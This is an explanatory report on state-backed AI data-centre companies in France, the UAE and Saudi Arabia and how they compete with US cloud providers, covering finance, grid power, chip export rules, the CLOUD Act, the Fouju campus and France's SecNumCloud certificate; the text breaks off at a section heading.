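# State-backed AI data centre companies in France, the UAE and Saudi Arabia as competitors to US cloud providers

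## What a national-champion AI data centre company is, and what it competes with

An AI data centre is a building that supplies electricity, cooling and network connections to thousands of specialised chips, on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of the GPUs come from one American company, Nvidia. The processing capacity they provide is usually called compute. Most organisations that need compute rent it from a cloud provider instead of buying the chips. The market leaders are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, all American and known as hyperscalers because each runs a worldwide cloud at very large scale.

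Some governments would rather not depend wholly on those three, so they support a domestic supplier. France supports Mistral, a Paris company that began in 2023 as a language-model developer and has since moved into data centres. The United Arab Emirates supports G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group with one subsidiary, Khazna, that builds data centres and another, Core42, that sells cloud services. Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 to do nearly all of this from the start. All three companies sell "sovereign" computing, though the word covers several different promises.

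### The layers of the business

The business has five layers, and a company can own some and rent the rest. The bottom layer is a site with a grid connection big enough to power the machines. The others, in ascending order, are the building with its cooling and backup power, the chips, the cloud software customers use to reserve chips and store data, and the AI models.

Power is where a state can help most quickly. In Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he asked the Saudi energy ministry to look for substations on government land, and that within six weeks 16 public bodies had found 211 plots with more than 14 gigawatts (GW) of capacity to draw on. Most of these potential sites may never host a data centre, but a private developer would struggle even to get such a list.

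These companies often don't own the buildings that house their chips. Mistral is putting its first large batch of chips into a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, that the French firm Eclairion owns and runs, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026). Humain has a similar arrangement for part of a planned 360-megawatt (MW) project in north-west Saudi Arabia. The developer DataVolt contributes the financing, construction and operating expertise. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* gives 2028 as the expected date for the first 100 MW.

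AI chips are expensive. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million towards 13,800 GPUs, or about $60,000 of debt per GPU. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the seven lenders, described the loan as "limited recourse", which means that the banks rely mainly on the project and its income for repayment and have only a limited claim on the rest of the company. Such lenders care a lot about who will rent the machines, so they want an anchor tenant, a customer whose long commitment to a large part of a data centre makes it possible to finance. Middle East AI News reported that Humain had launched all its clusters so far with large customer agreements already in place.

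| Layer | A hyperscaler | Mistral | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Secures sites and power in many countries | Relies on Eclairion at its first large site | Develops sites in Abu Dhabi | Draws on government land and state-financed grid links |
| Building | Builds some, leases others | Uses Eclairion's | Builds, through Khazna | Builds, partly with partners |
| Chips | Buys Nvidia's and designs its own | Buys Nvidia's | Buys American chips | Buys American chips |
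| Cloud software | Its own, very broad | Its own, since buying Koyeb | Core42's, partly with Microsoft | Humain Cloud |
| Models | Its own and other developers' | Its own, the original business | Its own, chiefly Arabic | Its own, chiefly Arabic |

The chip row matters most. Unlike any of the champions, Google and Amazon design processors of their own, which gives them some protection against Nvidia's prices and delivery dates.

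Higher up the stack, the champions are filling gaps. Mistral had models but little cloud software until February 2026, when it bought Koyeb, a platform that runs customers' programs without their having to manage servers. According to IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* (2026), the purchase lets Mistral take a customer from building a model to running it at scale without a third party's platform. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, its September 2026 funding announcement, Mistral AI claims to be the only AI company in the world building the full stack. Whether it is depends on how one defines the stack. Mistral's version includes open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own machines. Google has covered all five layers for years, and Fortune (2025) reported that Humain also aims to be a "full stack" company.

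A champion therefore overlaps only partly with the hyperscalers. It competes with them when it rents out GPUs, cloud services or models, but may want one as a tenant when it offers land, power and finished buildings.

### Four tests of a national champion

A national champion is a company that a government favours so that the country has its own supplier. The government can favour it in four ways: by owning it, lending to it or investing in it, buying from it, or negotiating on its behalf. These can serve as tests of whether a company is a national champion, though most companies meet only some of them, or meet some only partly.

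Humain comes closest to meeting all the criteria. It is owned by the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the oil company Aramco holds a 49% stake, but the Saudi state controls Aramco too, so Humain meets the ownership test either way. The state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed on 8 November 2026 to lend Humain up to $667 million. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses Humain's cloud, according to Middle East AI News. Humain also timed agreements with Nvidia, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI to coincide with the crown prince's visit to the United States in November 2025.

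G42 is harder to classify by ownership. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls the company. His control differs from ownership by a ministry, but it would be odd to call G42 private in the ordinary sense. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, has invested in G42, and Core42 is working with Microsoft on a cloud for the Abu Dhabi government. G42 meets the diplomatic test most clearly. In May 2025 the UAE and US presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW campus that G42 is to build in Abu Dhabi, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) used the phrase "national AI champion" for the company.

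Mistral fails the first test. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, became its largest shareholder in September 2025 with an 11% stake, Euronews (2025) reported. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the founders and employees would keep a majority, according to Oninvest. A €3 billion round led by Samsung Electronics in September 2026 will have diluted their holdings. Mistral has also received smaller amounts of public money. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, holds shares and was one of the seven lenders in March 2026, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg invested in the latest round. Mistral has a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry. President Macron has encouraged large French companies to do business with it and presented it as a main beneficiary of a €109 billion national AI plan, The Daily Upside reported.

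The Saudi state can tell Humain what to build and for whom. The French state can lend to Mistral, buy from it and try to persuade it, but Mistral's private shareholders could still decide to pursue better business elsewhere.

### What "sovereign" can mean

Sellers use the word "sovereign" for at least four things, and a service can have one without the others. Data residency means the data stays inside the country, whoever owns the servers. Operation by local staff means the people with administrator access live in the country and work for a local employer. Legal sovereignty means foreign courts and governments have no power over the service, usually because of who owns and operates it. Security of chip supply means no foreign government or company can cut off future deliveries.

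A hyperscaler's data centre in Paris provides data residency and, with French staff, can provide local operation as well. Its legal sovereignty is doubtful because an American company owns it, but it may be the safest choice for chip supply. Mistral's position is nearly the reverse, since it is a French company with a French site but gets all its GPUs from Nvidia.

Mistral's own definition also has four parts, but different ones: data that stays within the customer's organisation, models the customer can control and adapt, private and predictable compute, and systems the customer can audit. These are promises about the customer's control over its supplier. They don't cover where the chips come from or which country's courts can give the supplier orders.

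### How an American order reaches a server abroad

The foreign law that European buyers mention most is the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. It grew out of a drugs case in which American investigators obtained a warrant in 2013 for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft handed over the account details, which it kept in the United States, but refused to produce the emails because they were stored in a data centre in Dublin. It did not deny that it could retrieve them from computers in the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the case was before the Supreme Court when the new law made it moot. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* sets out the history and the procedure, which runs roughly as follows for the contents of a customer's files or messages.

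1. Investigators identify a provider over which American courts have jurisdiction. A company with its headquarters in the United States always qualifies.
2. They ask a judge for a warrant, with a sworn statement showing probable cause that the account contains evidence of a particular crime. Lesser orders are enough for subscriber details such as names and means of payment.
3. They serve the warrant on the provider. The country where the servers stand plays no part.
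4. The provider must produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control". Section 2713 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* adds that it makes no difference whether the data is inside or outside the United States.
5. The provider complies, or asks the court to cancel or narrow the demand.

Because of step four, data residency alone gives little protection. The duty falls on the company, so it still applies when the server is in France.

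American authorities' power to demand data from cloud providers has limits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) stresses that warrants must be specific, that bulk collection is not allowed, and that the CLOUD Act gave American courts no jurisdiction over companies they could not already reach. It adds that many other countries, including France, claim the same power over providers on their own soil. The Department is defending its own law, but the comparison is fair. A customer who moves from Microsoft to a French provider has its data exposed to French orders instead of American ones, which is the whole attraction for a French ministry but may not appeal to a foreign customer.

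The Act lets a provider challenge an order that would make it break foreign law, but only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and only if the foreign country has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia signed the first two agreements. For other countries, a provider has to rely on comity, the older doctrine under which courts respect foreign law. That usually requires the provider to show that it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict and still faces severe penalties abroad.

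The meaning of "control" is unsettled. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) observes that the Act does not define the phrase in step four, and companies put considerable effort into designing services around that ambiguity. It is unclear, for example, whether an American company controls data when it only supplies the software and a local company runs the servers. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that customers outside the United States can shelter data from exclusive American reach by changing how their cloud is managed. France has built protection against American orders for data into SecNumCloud, its security qualification for cloud services. According to the Justice Department, a foreign company that deliberately does business in the United States may also come under American jurisdiction,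 and this becomes more likely the more business it does there. A champion that succeeds in the American market could therefore lose some of the legal independence from the United States that it sells at home.

### Why the chips can need a licence

Chip supply depends on a different body of American law. The United States treats the most powerful AI chips as having both civilian and military uses, because the processors that answer customer queries can also help design weapons or analyse intelligence. To export them to certain destinations, sellers therefore need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls such exports. The rules can cover chips made in Taiwan, because American design and tools go into them. Officials also worry about diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes the chips, or remote access to them, to someone who could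 not have bought them directly, above all in China, so a licence can set conditions on security and on who may use the chips. In August 2025 Humain had local approval to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips, but Amin acknowledged that the purchase still depended on the American government, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025).

### From megawatts to chips

Companies usually announce data centres in megawatts and chip purchases in units, so comparing projects requires converting between the two. Two announcements from 2026 give both numbers. Mistral's March financing was for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs in a 44 MW facility, which Mistral then expected to open in the second quarter. In October, Humain announced a plan for up to 84 MW, which it estimated as equivalent to about 27,000 GPUs.

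13,800 GPUs ÷ 44 MW ≈ 314 GPUs per MW

27,000 GPUs ÷ 84 MW ≈ 321 GPUs per MW

One megawatt therefore supports about 315 to 320 GPUs, at a little over 3 kilowatts each. That is far more than the chip itself draws, because it includes each GPU's share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking around it, and perhaps of the cooling.

The close match is partly luck. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) relays a breakdown of the Saudi plan from The National. The first phase is 14 MW for about 6,000 B300 chips, or nearly 430 per megawatt. The second is 70 MW for about 21,000 chips of the next generation, Vera Rubin, or about 300 per megawatt. An earlier Humain plan, for 18,000 chips in 50 MW according to EnterpriseAM, works out at 360. Chip counts are not directly comparable across generations, because newer chips tend to draw more power and do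 more work each. A megawatt of newer chips therefore holds fewer GPUs but provides more compute.

It is also unclear what the megawatts measure. The clearest measure is IT load, the power available to the computers alone. If Mistral's 44 MW were the supply to the whole site, and cooling and other overheads added a quarter to what the computers use, the IT load would be about 35 MW and the ratio would rise to 390. The published wording doesn't make clear which is meant. Chowdhry, in *Mistral AI*, attributes the 44 MW to the new facility, but Linklaters wrote that the deal "brings Mistral AI's powered capacity to 44 MW", which could be a company total that includes older machines.

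Grid connections are even more misleading. Humain signed two loans in November 2026. One pays for GPUs with roughly 25 MW of IT load, which is about 8,000 GPUs at 320 per megawatt. The other pays for no chips, only for substations and lines that could one day serve 1 GW, enough for 320,000 GPUs at the same ratio.

The conversion is accurate enough to identify claims that look out of scale. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 MW of capacity over five years, with "several hundred thousand" GPUs. At 320 GPUs per megawatt, 500 MW holds 160,000, and even the B300 ratio gives only about 215,000. Nvidia may have expected a much denser design, or it may have been counting differently. A modern Nvidia GPU package contains two pieces of silicon, and the company has been inconsistent about whether to count it as one GPU or two. It first named its Vera Rubin rack NVL144 and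 later renamed it NVL72. If the 2025 figure counted each piece of silicon, 160,000 packages would make 320,000 "GPUs", which would match the announcement.

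## Mistral and the Fouju campus in France

### From models to machines

For its first two years, Mistral trained its models on other companies' computers. In April 2025 it decided to run its own, and that June it announced Mistral Compute, a service that rents out GPUs with the software needed to use them. According to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure*, the service was to use 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in Essonne, the department just south of Paris. The launch partners were the bank BNP Paribas, the defence electronics group Thales and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models.

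Mistral moved quickly, judging by its published timeline for the service. The first racks arrived in July 2025 and went into production use in February 2026. The first outside customers joined in March, eleven months after the decision. It helped that Eclairion provided the building and Mistral only had to equip it. The company still had to learn to maintain hardware, and its chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, has described his team "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers" to get the cluster up to speed.

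Lacroix said Mistral went into this business because compute was becoming scarce and it wanted to secure enough for itself and its customers. Mensch, the chief executive, gave a more commercial reason, arguing that a supplier has to own the full stack to get AI working inside large companies. VentureBeat (2026), which covered both speeches at Mistral's first conference in May 2026, put the cost of the programme at €4 billion across France and Sweden.

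### What the French state wants

French officials often begin their case for data centres with the country's electricity, most of which comes from nuclear plants. President Macron promoted that supply and the available building land when he hosted an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. In a January 2026 press release, Xavier Piechaczyk, head of the national grid operator RTE, said France had enough low-carbon electricity both to help industry move off fossil fuels and to supply world-scale data centres (RTE, 2026).

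The second motive is autonomy. Olivier Sichel runs Caisse des Dépôts, a state financial institution that invests public and regulated savings. In Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), he called innovating without relying on foreign actors "an imperative for Europe". The US government had already shown the risk of such reliance in June 2026, when it limited foreign access to two advanced models from the American developer Anthropic. In Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, alluded to politics in the supply of AI.

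France also wants to keep an AI developer of its own, and a developer without enough compute will fall behind or come to depend on a company that has it. The campus planned at Fouju, south-east of Paris, is partly meant to address this problem. When the campus's owners announced an expansion in June 2026, they called Mistral their "anchor French AI champion" and promised it compute at scale (Gulf Today, 2026).

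These motives can conflict. Cheap nuclear power attracts American cloud companies as much as French ones, and Piechaczyk presented it as a draw for French, European and international businesses. A minister who cares mainly about investment can welcome any data centre, but one who cares about autonomy has to consider who runs it.

### The sites

Mistral has one site in use, two smaller or later ones on the way, and a reservation at Fouju. It doesn't own any of the buildings outright.

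| Site | Whose building | Power | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, Essonne | Eclairion | 44 MW | Training models since early 2026; Nvidia still described the 44 MW centre as under construction in June 2026 |
| Les Ulis, Essonne | Digital Realty | 10 MW | Announced May 2026, with opening planned for the third quarter |
| Borlänge, Sweden | EcoDataCenter | Part of the 200 MW target | In development through 2027, as of May 2026 |
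| Fouju, Seine-et-Marne | Campus AI, in which Mistral holds shares | 96 MW, rising to 200 MW | Works started September 2026; opening planned for early 2028 |

Sources give two chip counts for the first site, 18,000 and 13,800. The June 2025 launch gave 18,000 as the planned first deployment, and a June 2026 NVIDIA post describes 18,000 "GB200 systems" as already operational. The March 2026 bank loan helps to pay for 13,800 GB300 chips, a later version of the same Grace Blackwell design. The 13,800 figure is more reliable because seven banks lent against it and the law firms on both sides of the deal give the same number.

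Adding the two figures gives 31,800 GPUs, which is too many for the 44 MW power supply. That would be more than 720 per megawatt, while Humain's plans work out at between 300 and 430. The total may instead have been 18,000. The name "Grace Blackwell" covers both versions, so 4,200 GB200 chips delivered in 2025 and 13,800 GB300 chips bought in 2026 would make exactly 18,000. That is about 410 per megawatt, within the range of Humain's plans. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and it would mean that Nvidia mislabelled most of the chips in its June post.

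The 44 MW may instead supply only the GB300 chips, with the older machines powered separately, though Linklaters' wording suggests it is a company total. Until Mistral publishes a breakdown, the safest reading is that 18,000 is the number of chips planned for the first deployment, 13,800 is the number in the bank-financed purchase, and the two should not be added together.

Lacroix said in May 2026 that an existing 40 MW facility had been used to train models since early that year. A month later Nvidia wrote that Mistral was building a new 44 MW data centre in the same town. These accounts can both be true if the GB200 machines were already running while technicians were installing the GB300s.

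The Les Ulis site is for inference, which means running finished models for customers, rather than training. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) presents the site as a way to get direct control over capacity. However, the landlord is Digital Realty, an American data centre company, which is leasing Mistral 10 MW on its Paris South campus, according to Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026). An American warrant served on Digital Realty would probably yield little, because a landlord of this kind supplies space, power and cooling and normally has no access to the data on its tenants' servers. American ownership would matter more if Washington ordered American companies to stop serving a particular customer.

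Mistral's site in Borlänge, Sweden, will get Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Grace Blackwell. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026) lists Sweden among Mistral's existing facilities, but Lacroix, the better authority, described the site that same week as one to develop through 2027.

Whether Mistral will meet its target of 200 MW by the end of 2027 depends on what counts towards it. Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis add up to 54 MW. If only operating capacity counts, another 146 MW has to come from Borlänge or from sites beyond these four, because Fouju opens too late. But Linklaters describes an ambition to "secure" 200 MW, and a signed reservation would meet that ambition. By September 2026 Mistral had secured 96 MW at Fouju, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). With reservations included,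 it therefore had 150 MW, not counting Borlänge in Sweden.

The 2030 target of 1 GW will be much harder to reach. The March loan, which mainly pays for chips, works out to roughly $19 million per megawatt for 44 MW. At that price, a gigawatt would cost about $19 billion, not far below Mistral's $24 billion valuation in September 2026. The €4 billion programme would cover roughly the first 200 MW. For the rest, Mistral will have to raise more money or find customers who pay in advance.

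Mistral may also use data centres outside Europe. In August 2026 it announced a collaboration with Humain worth hundreds of millions of euros, which mostly concerns Arabic-language and other models. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026), Mistral will "explore" using Humain's data centres for customers in the region, which commits it to very little.

### How the $830 million loan works

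Mistral borrowed the money in two parts, about $720 million and €94 million, according to Gide, its law firm on the deal. The lenders were BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, MUFG, Natixis and two public institutions, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, which belongs to the state-owned post office. Linklaters describes the deal as Europe's first limited-recourse financing of GPUs.

The collateral matters because the banks depend mainly on what these machines earn, but neither law firm lists it. In project finance, lenders usually take security over the equipment, the customer contracts and the bank accounts that customers pay into. GPUs are worse collateral than a building because they lose value each time Nvidia releases a faster one, and the next generation is already on its way to Sweden. The customer contracts therefore protect lenders better than the GPUs do.

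Neither firm gives the loan's interest rate or length. To illustrate what the revenue has to cover, suppose Mistral repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over five years at 7% interest.

$830 million × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻⁵) ≈ $202 million a year

$202 million ÷ 13,800 GPUs ≈ $14,670 per GPU per year

$14,670 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $1.67 per GPU per hour

Each GPU would have to bring in $1.67 for every hour of the year to repay the banks. If customers rent only 80% of the hours, the figure rises to about $2.09. Neither figure includes the rent to Eclairion, electricity, repairs or staff.

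This looks manageable for the company as a whole, since $202 million is about a fifth of the $1 billion in annual recurring revenue that Bergqvist expects by the end of 2026. But much of that revenue comes from software and models, and the banks have only a limited claim on it. Mistral also faces a currency risk, because most of the debt is in dollars while many of its customers pay in euros. Both law firms had lawyers working on hedging.

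Mistral will use some of the machines to train its own models, which earns the project nothing unless the parent company pays it for the time. Gide wrote that the capacity "will notably be made available to Nvidia", but didn't give the share or the price. If Nvidia is renting a large part, it is providing some of the income that pays for the chips it sold. That would reassure the banks, but it would make the loan weaker evidence that Europeans want to rent sovereign compute.

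### Who the customers are

As of August 2026, most of Mistral's customers ran its models on their own machines or in a cloud they already had, not in its data centres, the company acknowledged when it introduced new ways to buy its compute. BNP Paribas, for example, runs the models on its own premises for security reasons, and 65,000 people have access to the resulting platform. The bank also uses Mistral's agents to check new clients' identity documents, and a representative said the share of incomplete files had fallen from 80% to 10%.

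Manufacturers buy models that Mistral adapts to their engineering data. BMW wants them for crash simulation, and ASML for designing parts and diagnosing faults in its chip-making machines. Several governments buy AI for public services. France's employment agency, France Travail, uses AI agents to help job-seekers, and Morocco is working with Mistral on models that understand Moroccan Arabic and Amazigh. Luxembourg, Greece, Slovakia and Singapore are also customers. Mistral had more than 125 customers in September 2026, according to Landauro and Howcroft.

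Mistral works with the French armed forces. Mensch defended this work in May 2026, a few days after Pope Leo warned against the use of AI in warfare. He told reporters that Europe's adversaries were already using the technology, so "we do need to have our own capabilities". Airbus is also using Mistral's models in its defence and space divisions and in its airliners, and DSO, Singapore's defence research organisation, was an early partner for the product customers use to train models on their own data.

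The armed forces' contracts show that at least one demanding buyer values Mistral's legal independence, but they aren't evidence of demand for the company's data centres. A military customer has even stronger reasons than a bank to run the models on its own machines, and the reports of these contracts don't mention renting GPUs.

Customers did not make large commitments to rent the compute itself until the summer of 2026, and the biggest known one is from Microsoft, a hyperscaler. On 21 July Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft would spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European capacity. Mistral is adding thousands of Vera Rubin chips to provide it. Microsoft will use the capacity to develop AI and deliver its own cloud services. It already owned shares in Mistral and did not buy more as part of the deal.

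The deal is close to ideal for Mistral, because Microsoft is the kind of anchor tenant lenders like and it committed before Mistral had built all the capacity. It is more awkward for the French state, because part of the country's independent compute will now serve an American cloud.

Dastin, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, described the arrangement as giving regulated industries an alternative to infrastructure under American control. The building and machines are outside American control, but customers will reach them through Microsoft's Azure, so the CLOUD Act would still apply if Microsoft can retrieve customers' files from Mistral's machines. The two companies could design the service to prevent such access, but their announcement doesn't address this.

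Three weeks later Mistral introduced European Compute Units. A company commits money for several years and gets access to compute that Mistral will build later, which it can use for any of Mistral's compute products. The scheme is meant to gather enough long-term demand to justify building on a scale that no single customer could support. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that partners commit for about five years with no early exit. In effect, they help Mistral raise finance and carry the risk that the data centres arrive late.

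That article's title is overstated. The 1 GW is Mistral's construction target for 2030, and the company hasn't disclosed how much its partners have agreed to buy. The five partners are ASML, the travel-booking company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping line CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts.

Stanciuc rightly notes that an order from an investor reveals less about the market than one from a company with no stake, and ASML is Mistral's largest shareholder. The same applies to Microsoft and Nvidia. There is a similar doubt about Caisse des Dépôts, which part-owns Bpifrance and is the main owner of the post office, and through them has an interest in two of the seven banks in the March loan. Excluding these organisations, the known long-term buyers of Mistral's compute are Amadeus, Capgemini and CMA CGM. They are major companies and five years is a substantial commitment, but three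 customers are too few to show that Mistral has a broad market yet.

### Campus AI at Fouju

A joint venture called Campus AI (Campus IA in French) plans to build about a dozen data centres on 70 hectares of farmland near Fouju, a village of 650 people about 55 kilometres south-east of Paris. The campus would have a grid connection of 1.4 GW, more than thirty times the power at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

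The venture's four shareholders are Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and MGX, a state-backed AI investment company from Abu Dhabi. They launched it on 19 May 2025 at Choose France, the government's yearly summit for foreign investors, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). Three months earlier, Macron and the president of the UAE had agreed an AI partnership, and Campus AI is its most visible result.

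French law allows a project of this size to go through a public consultation before it applies for permits. The national public-debate commission appointed two independent monitors to oversee the Fouju consultation. *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), a report on the process, sets out the developer's plans. Phase one consists of three data centres, a training building and a temporary substation, and costs €8 billion. Phase two would add nine more data centres from 2029 and bring the total cost to between €30 billion and €50 billion. The developer looked at 55 sites in France and chose Fouju mainly because it had enough land and two 400-kilovolt lines nearby.

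In January 2026 Campus AI became the first project to sign a grid connection agreement under a fast-track procedure that RTE had announced at the Paris summit and the energy regulator had approved in spring 2025. The agreement provides 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, with equipment that can later carry 1,400 MW. During the consultation the developer had spoken of a temporary 700 MW substation by 2028, so the campus will open with about a third of that capacity.

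A grid connection is also an upper limit, and the site will use less. The regional environment authority estimated that the finished buildings would consume around 850 MW. At the earlier ratio of 320 GPUs per megawatt, that would support about 270,000 GPUs, compared with nearly 450,000 for the advertised 1.4 GW.

The permits arrived roughly on schedule, even though surveyors found a protected bird, the corn bunting, on the site in 2025. The discovery interrupted the first public inquiry into the change of land use and forced the developer to redraw the boundary. The local plan changed on 23 July 2026, after two more inquiries. The prefect, the state's representative in the department, issued the environmental permits on 29 July, and the building permit for phase one followed on 28 August.

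*Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the association of local municipalities, says works start in September 2026 and the first three data centres will be delivered in early 2028. However, its overview puts the phase-one works in 2027 and 2028, and archaeologists were due to keep digging across 15 hectares until the end of 2026. The work starting in September was probably ground preparation. World Construction Network reports that the French builder Eiffage has won the contract for a substation.

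No part of the Fouju campus is running, and its opening could be delayed. Blot reports in *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données* that opponents had filed six legal challenges by 23 October 2026. In France, such a challenge doesn't stop construction unless a judge suspends the permit, but it can make lenders hesitate.

Local opponents object to the project's scale, particularly its 613 backup generators. The head of an environmental group in the department accepts that France needs data centres, "but not monsters like this one". The mayor expects the project to bring in millions of euros a year in tax for the village, which has an annual budget of €650,000.

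Mistral became the Fouju campus's first founding customer on 1 June 2026. Its initial 96 MW would use two-fifths of the first grid connection's capacity, and the full 200 MW would use most of it. Participants in the consultation had criticised the lack of a firm commitment from any future operator. Signing Mistral only partly addresses that criticism, because the company is a shareholder as well as the tenant.

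At the same time, the partners announced plans to expand to 3 GW across France, with a second site they had yet to choose. So far, only the first 240 MW has a permit, a grid contract and a customer.

### Emirati capital and American chips

Most participants in the autumn 2025 consultation agreed that digital sovereignty was a good aim, but they disagreed about whether this project would serve it. Some argued that it could do little for French independence because most of its shareholders were foreign. Durand and Gillard record this as an opinion and give no percentages, and the joint press release from RTE and Campus AI lists the four shareholders without their stakes. Two of the four are foreign, but their combined stake could easily be more than half, since MGX has far more money to invest than Mistral.

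The two monitors were not satisfied with the developer's explanations. They asked it to separate its arguments about secure and resilient infrastructure from those about sovereignty, and to explain how it would protect data from foreign laws that apply abroad. They also suggested replacing the word "campus" with a more accurate term, such as "network of datacenters".

MGX is investing in the Fouju campus's landlord, so it can influence who gets space there and on what terms, and it will receive part of the profits. It has no obvious way to read a tenant's files, so a French company that stores data on Mistral's machines there has little to fear from Abu Dhabi. The French state has more reason to care about MGX's influence, because it has put public money and a scarce grid connection into the campus and may want French users to come first.

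Campus AI intends to lease or sell space to French, European or international cloud operators. Thibaud Desfossés, who runs it, said in January 2026 that it would serve the major players in cloud computing and AI, a description that best fits Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Dependence on Nvidia is harder to avoid because no French or European chip could replace Nvidia's. La Clé Publique concedes this but argues that sovereignty doesn't require a country to make every transistor itself, only to keep enough capacity and enough alternatives to have a choice. On this view, a country that imports chips is better off than one that also rents nearly all its compute from foreign hyperscalers. This seems right, up to a point. If relations with Washington broke down, a foreign provider could close a customer's account overnight, whereas GPUs already installed at Fouju would keep working. But they would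 be out of date within a few years, so owning them would protect France only temporarily.

The partners' reply is mostly about money. Desfossés said in June 2026 that "every gigawatt should compound value in France, not simply flow through it". He described the campus as an open platform that helps French suppliers move into more valuable work and gives French AI companies a scale they couldn't reach alone. The Eiffage contract is an example of the first benefit, and Mistral's 96 MW is an example of the second. These benefits are real, but they don't answer the objection about control, because Eiffage would earn the same from a substation if Google owned the whole site.

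During the consultation, the developer said that over 80% of French data sat in the United States and that the campus would help bring the data of French citizens and companies back under French and European control. The campus can do this in the halls that Mistral operates for its own customers. If a hall were let to an American cloud provider, the data there would be stored in France but still subject to the CLOUD Act.

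## France's SecNumCloud certificate and the American clouds that adapt to it

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to individual cloud services that pass an official test of whether they are beyond the reach of foreign law. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an order from the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, made the qualification compulsory when a private provider hosts the state's most sensitive data. To host this data, a private provider must be European-owned or work through a company that is.

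The test is strict enough to exclude some services sold as sovereign. Microsoft and Mistral promoted their July 2026 deal as sovereign AI for the most sensitive organisations, but Belfiore (2026) writes in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* that it does not meet the French definition.

### What the certificate requires

ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets out the current rules, version 3.2 of the scheme. This version mainly added protection against non-European law.

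Much of the document describes demanding but ordinary security practice. It covers encrypting stored data and network traffic, partitioning networks, logging events, monitoring outbound traffic and controlling access to the building. Independent auditors examine the architecture and try to break into the administration interface, and they return after any major change that could affect the service. For online software, they also audit the source code of its security functions.

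The staff chapter covers selection, hiring, security training, discipline and departures, but the location rules matter more for sovereignty. The provider must store and process customer data and technical data, such as logs and administrators' identities, in the European Union, and administrators must work from inside the EU. Customer support can come from elsewhere if the provider controls and supervises the access from the EU.

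ANSSI then sets conditions on ownership. The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU country. No single non-EU company may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, and non-EU companies together may not hold more than 39%. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board. ANSSI probably chose 39% because French company law presumes that a shareholder controls a company if it has more than 40% of the votes and no other shareholder has more.

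A qualified provider can still use a non-EU company's technology if that company has no technical means of obtaining customers' data and the provider can keep the service running without that company. Google and Microsoft rely on this rule.

The ownership caps could be a problem for Mistral if it wanted to qualify its own cloud. In September 2025 founders and employees held a majority and ASML held 11%, which left less than 39% for everyone else. The funding round a year later represented roughly 15% of the company, so investors other than ASML and the insiders could now hold as much as 48%. Some of them are European, including Bpifrance and Luxembourg, so Mistral may well be under the limit, but this isn't certain.

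### Who has to use it

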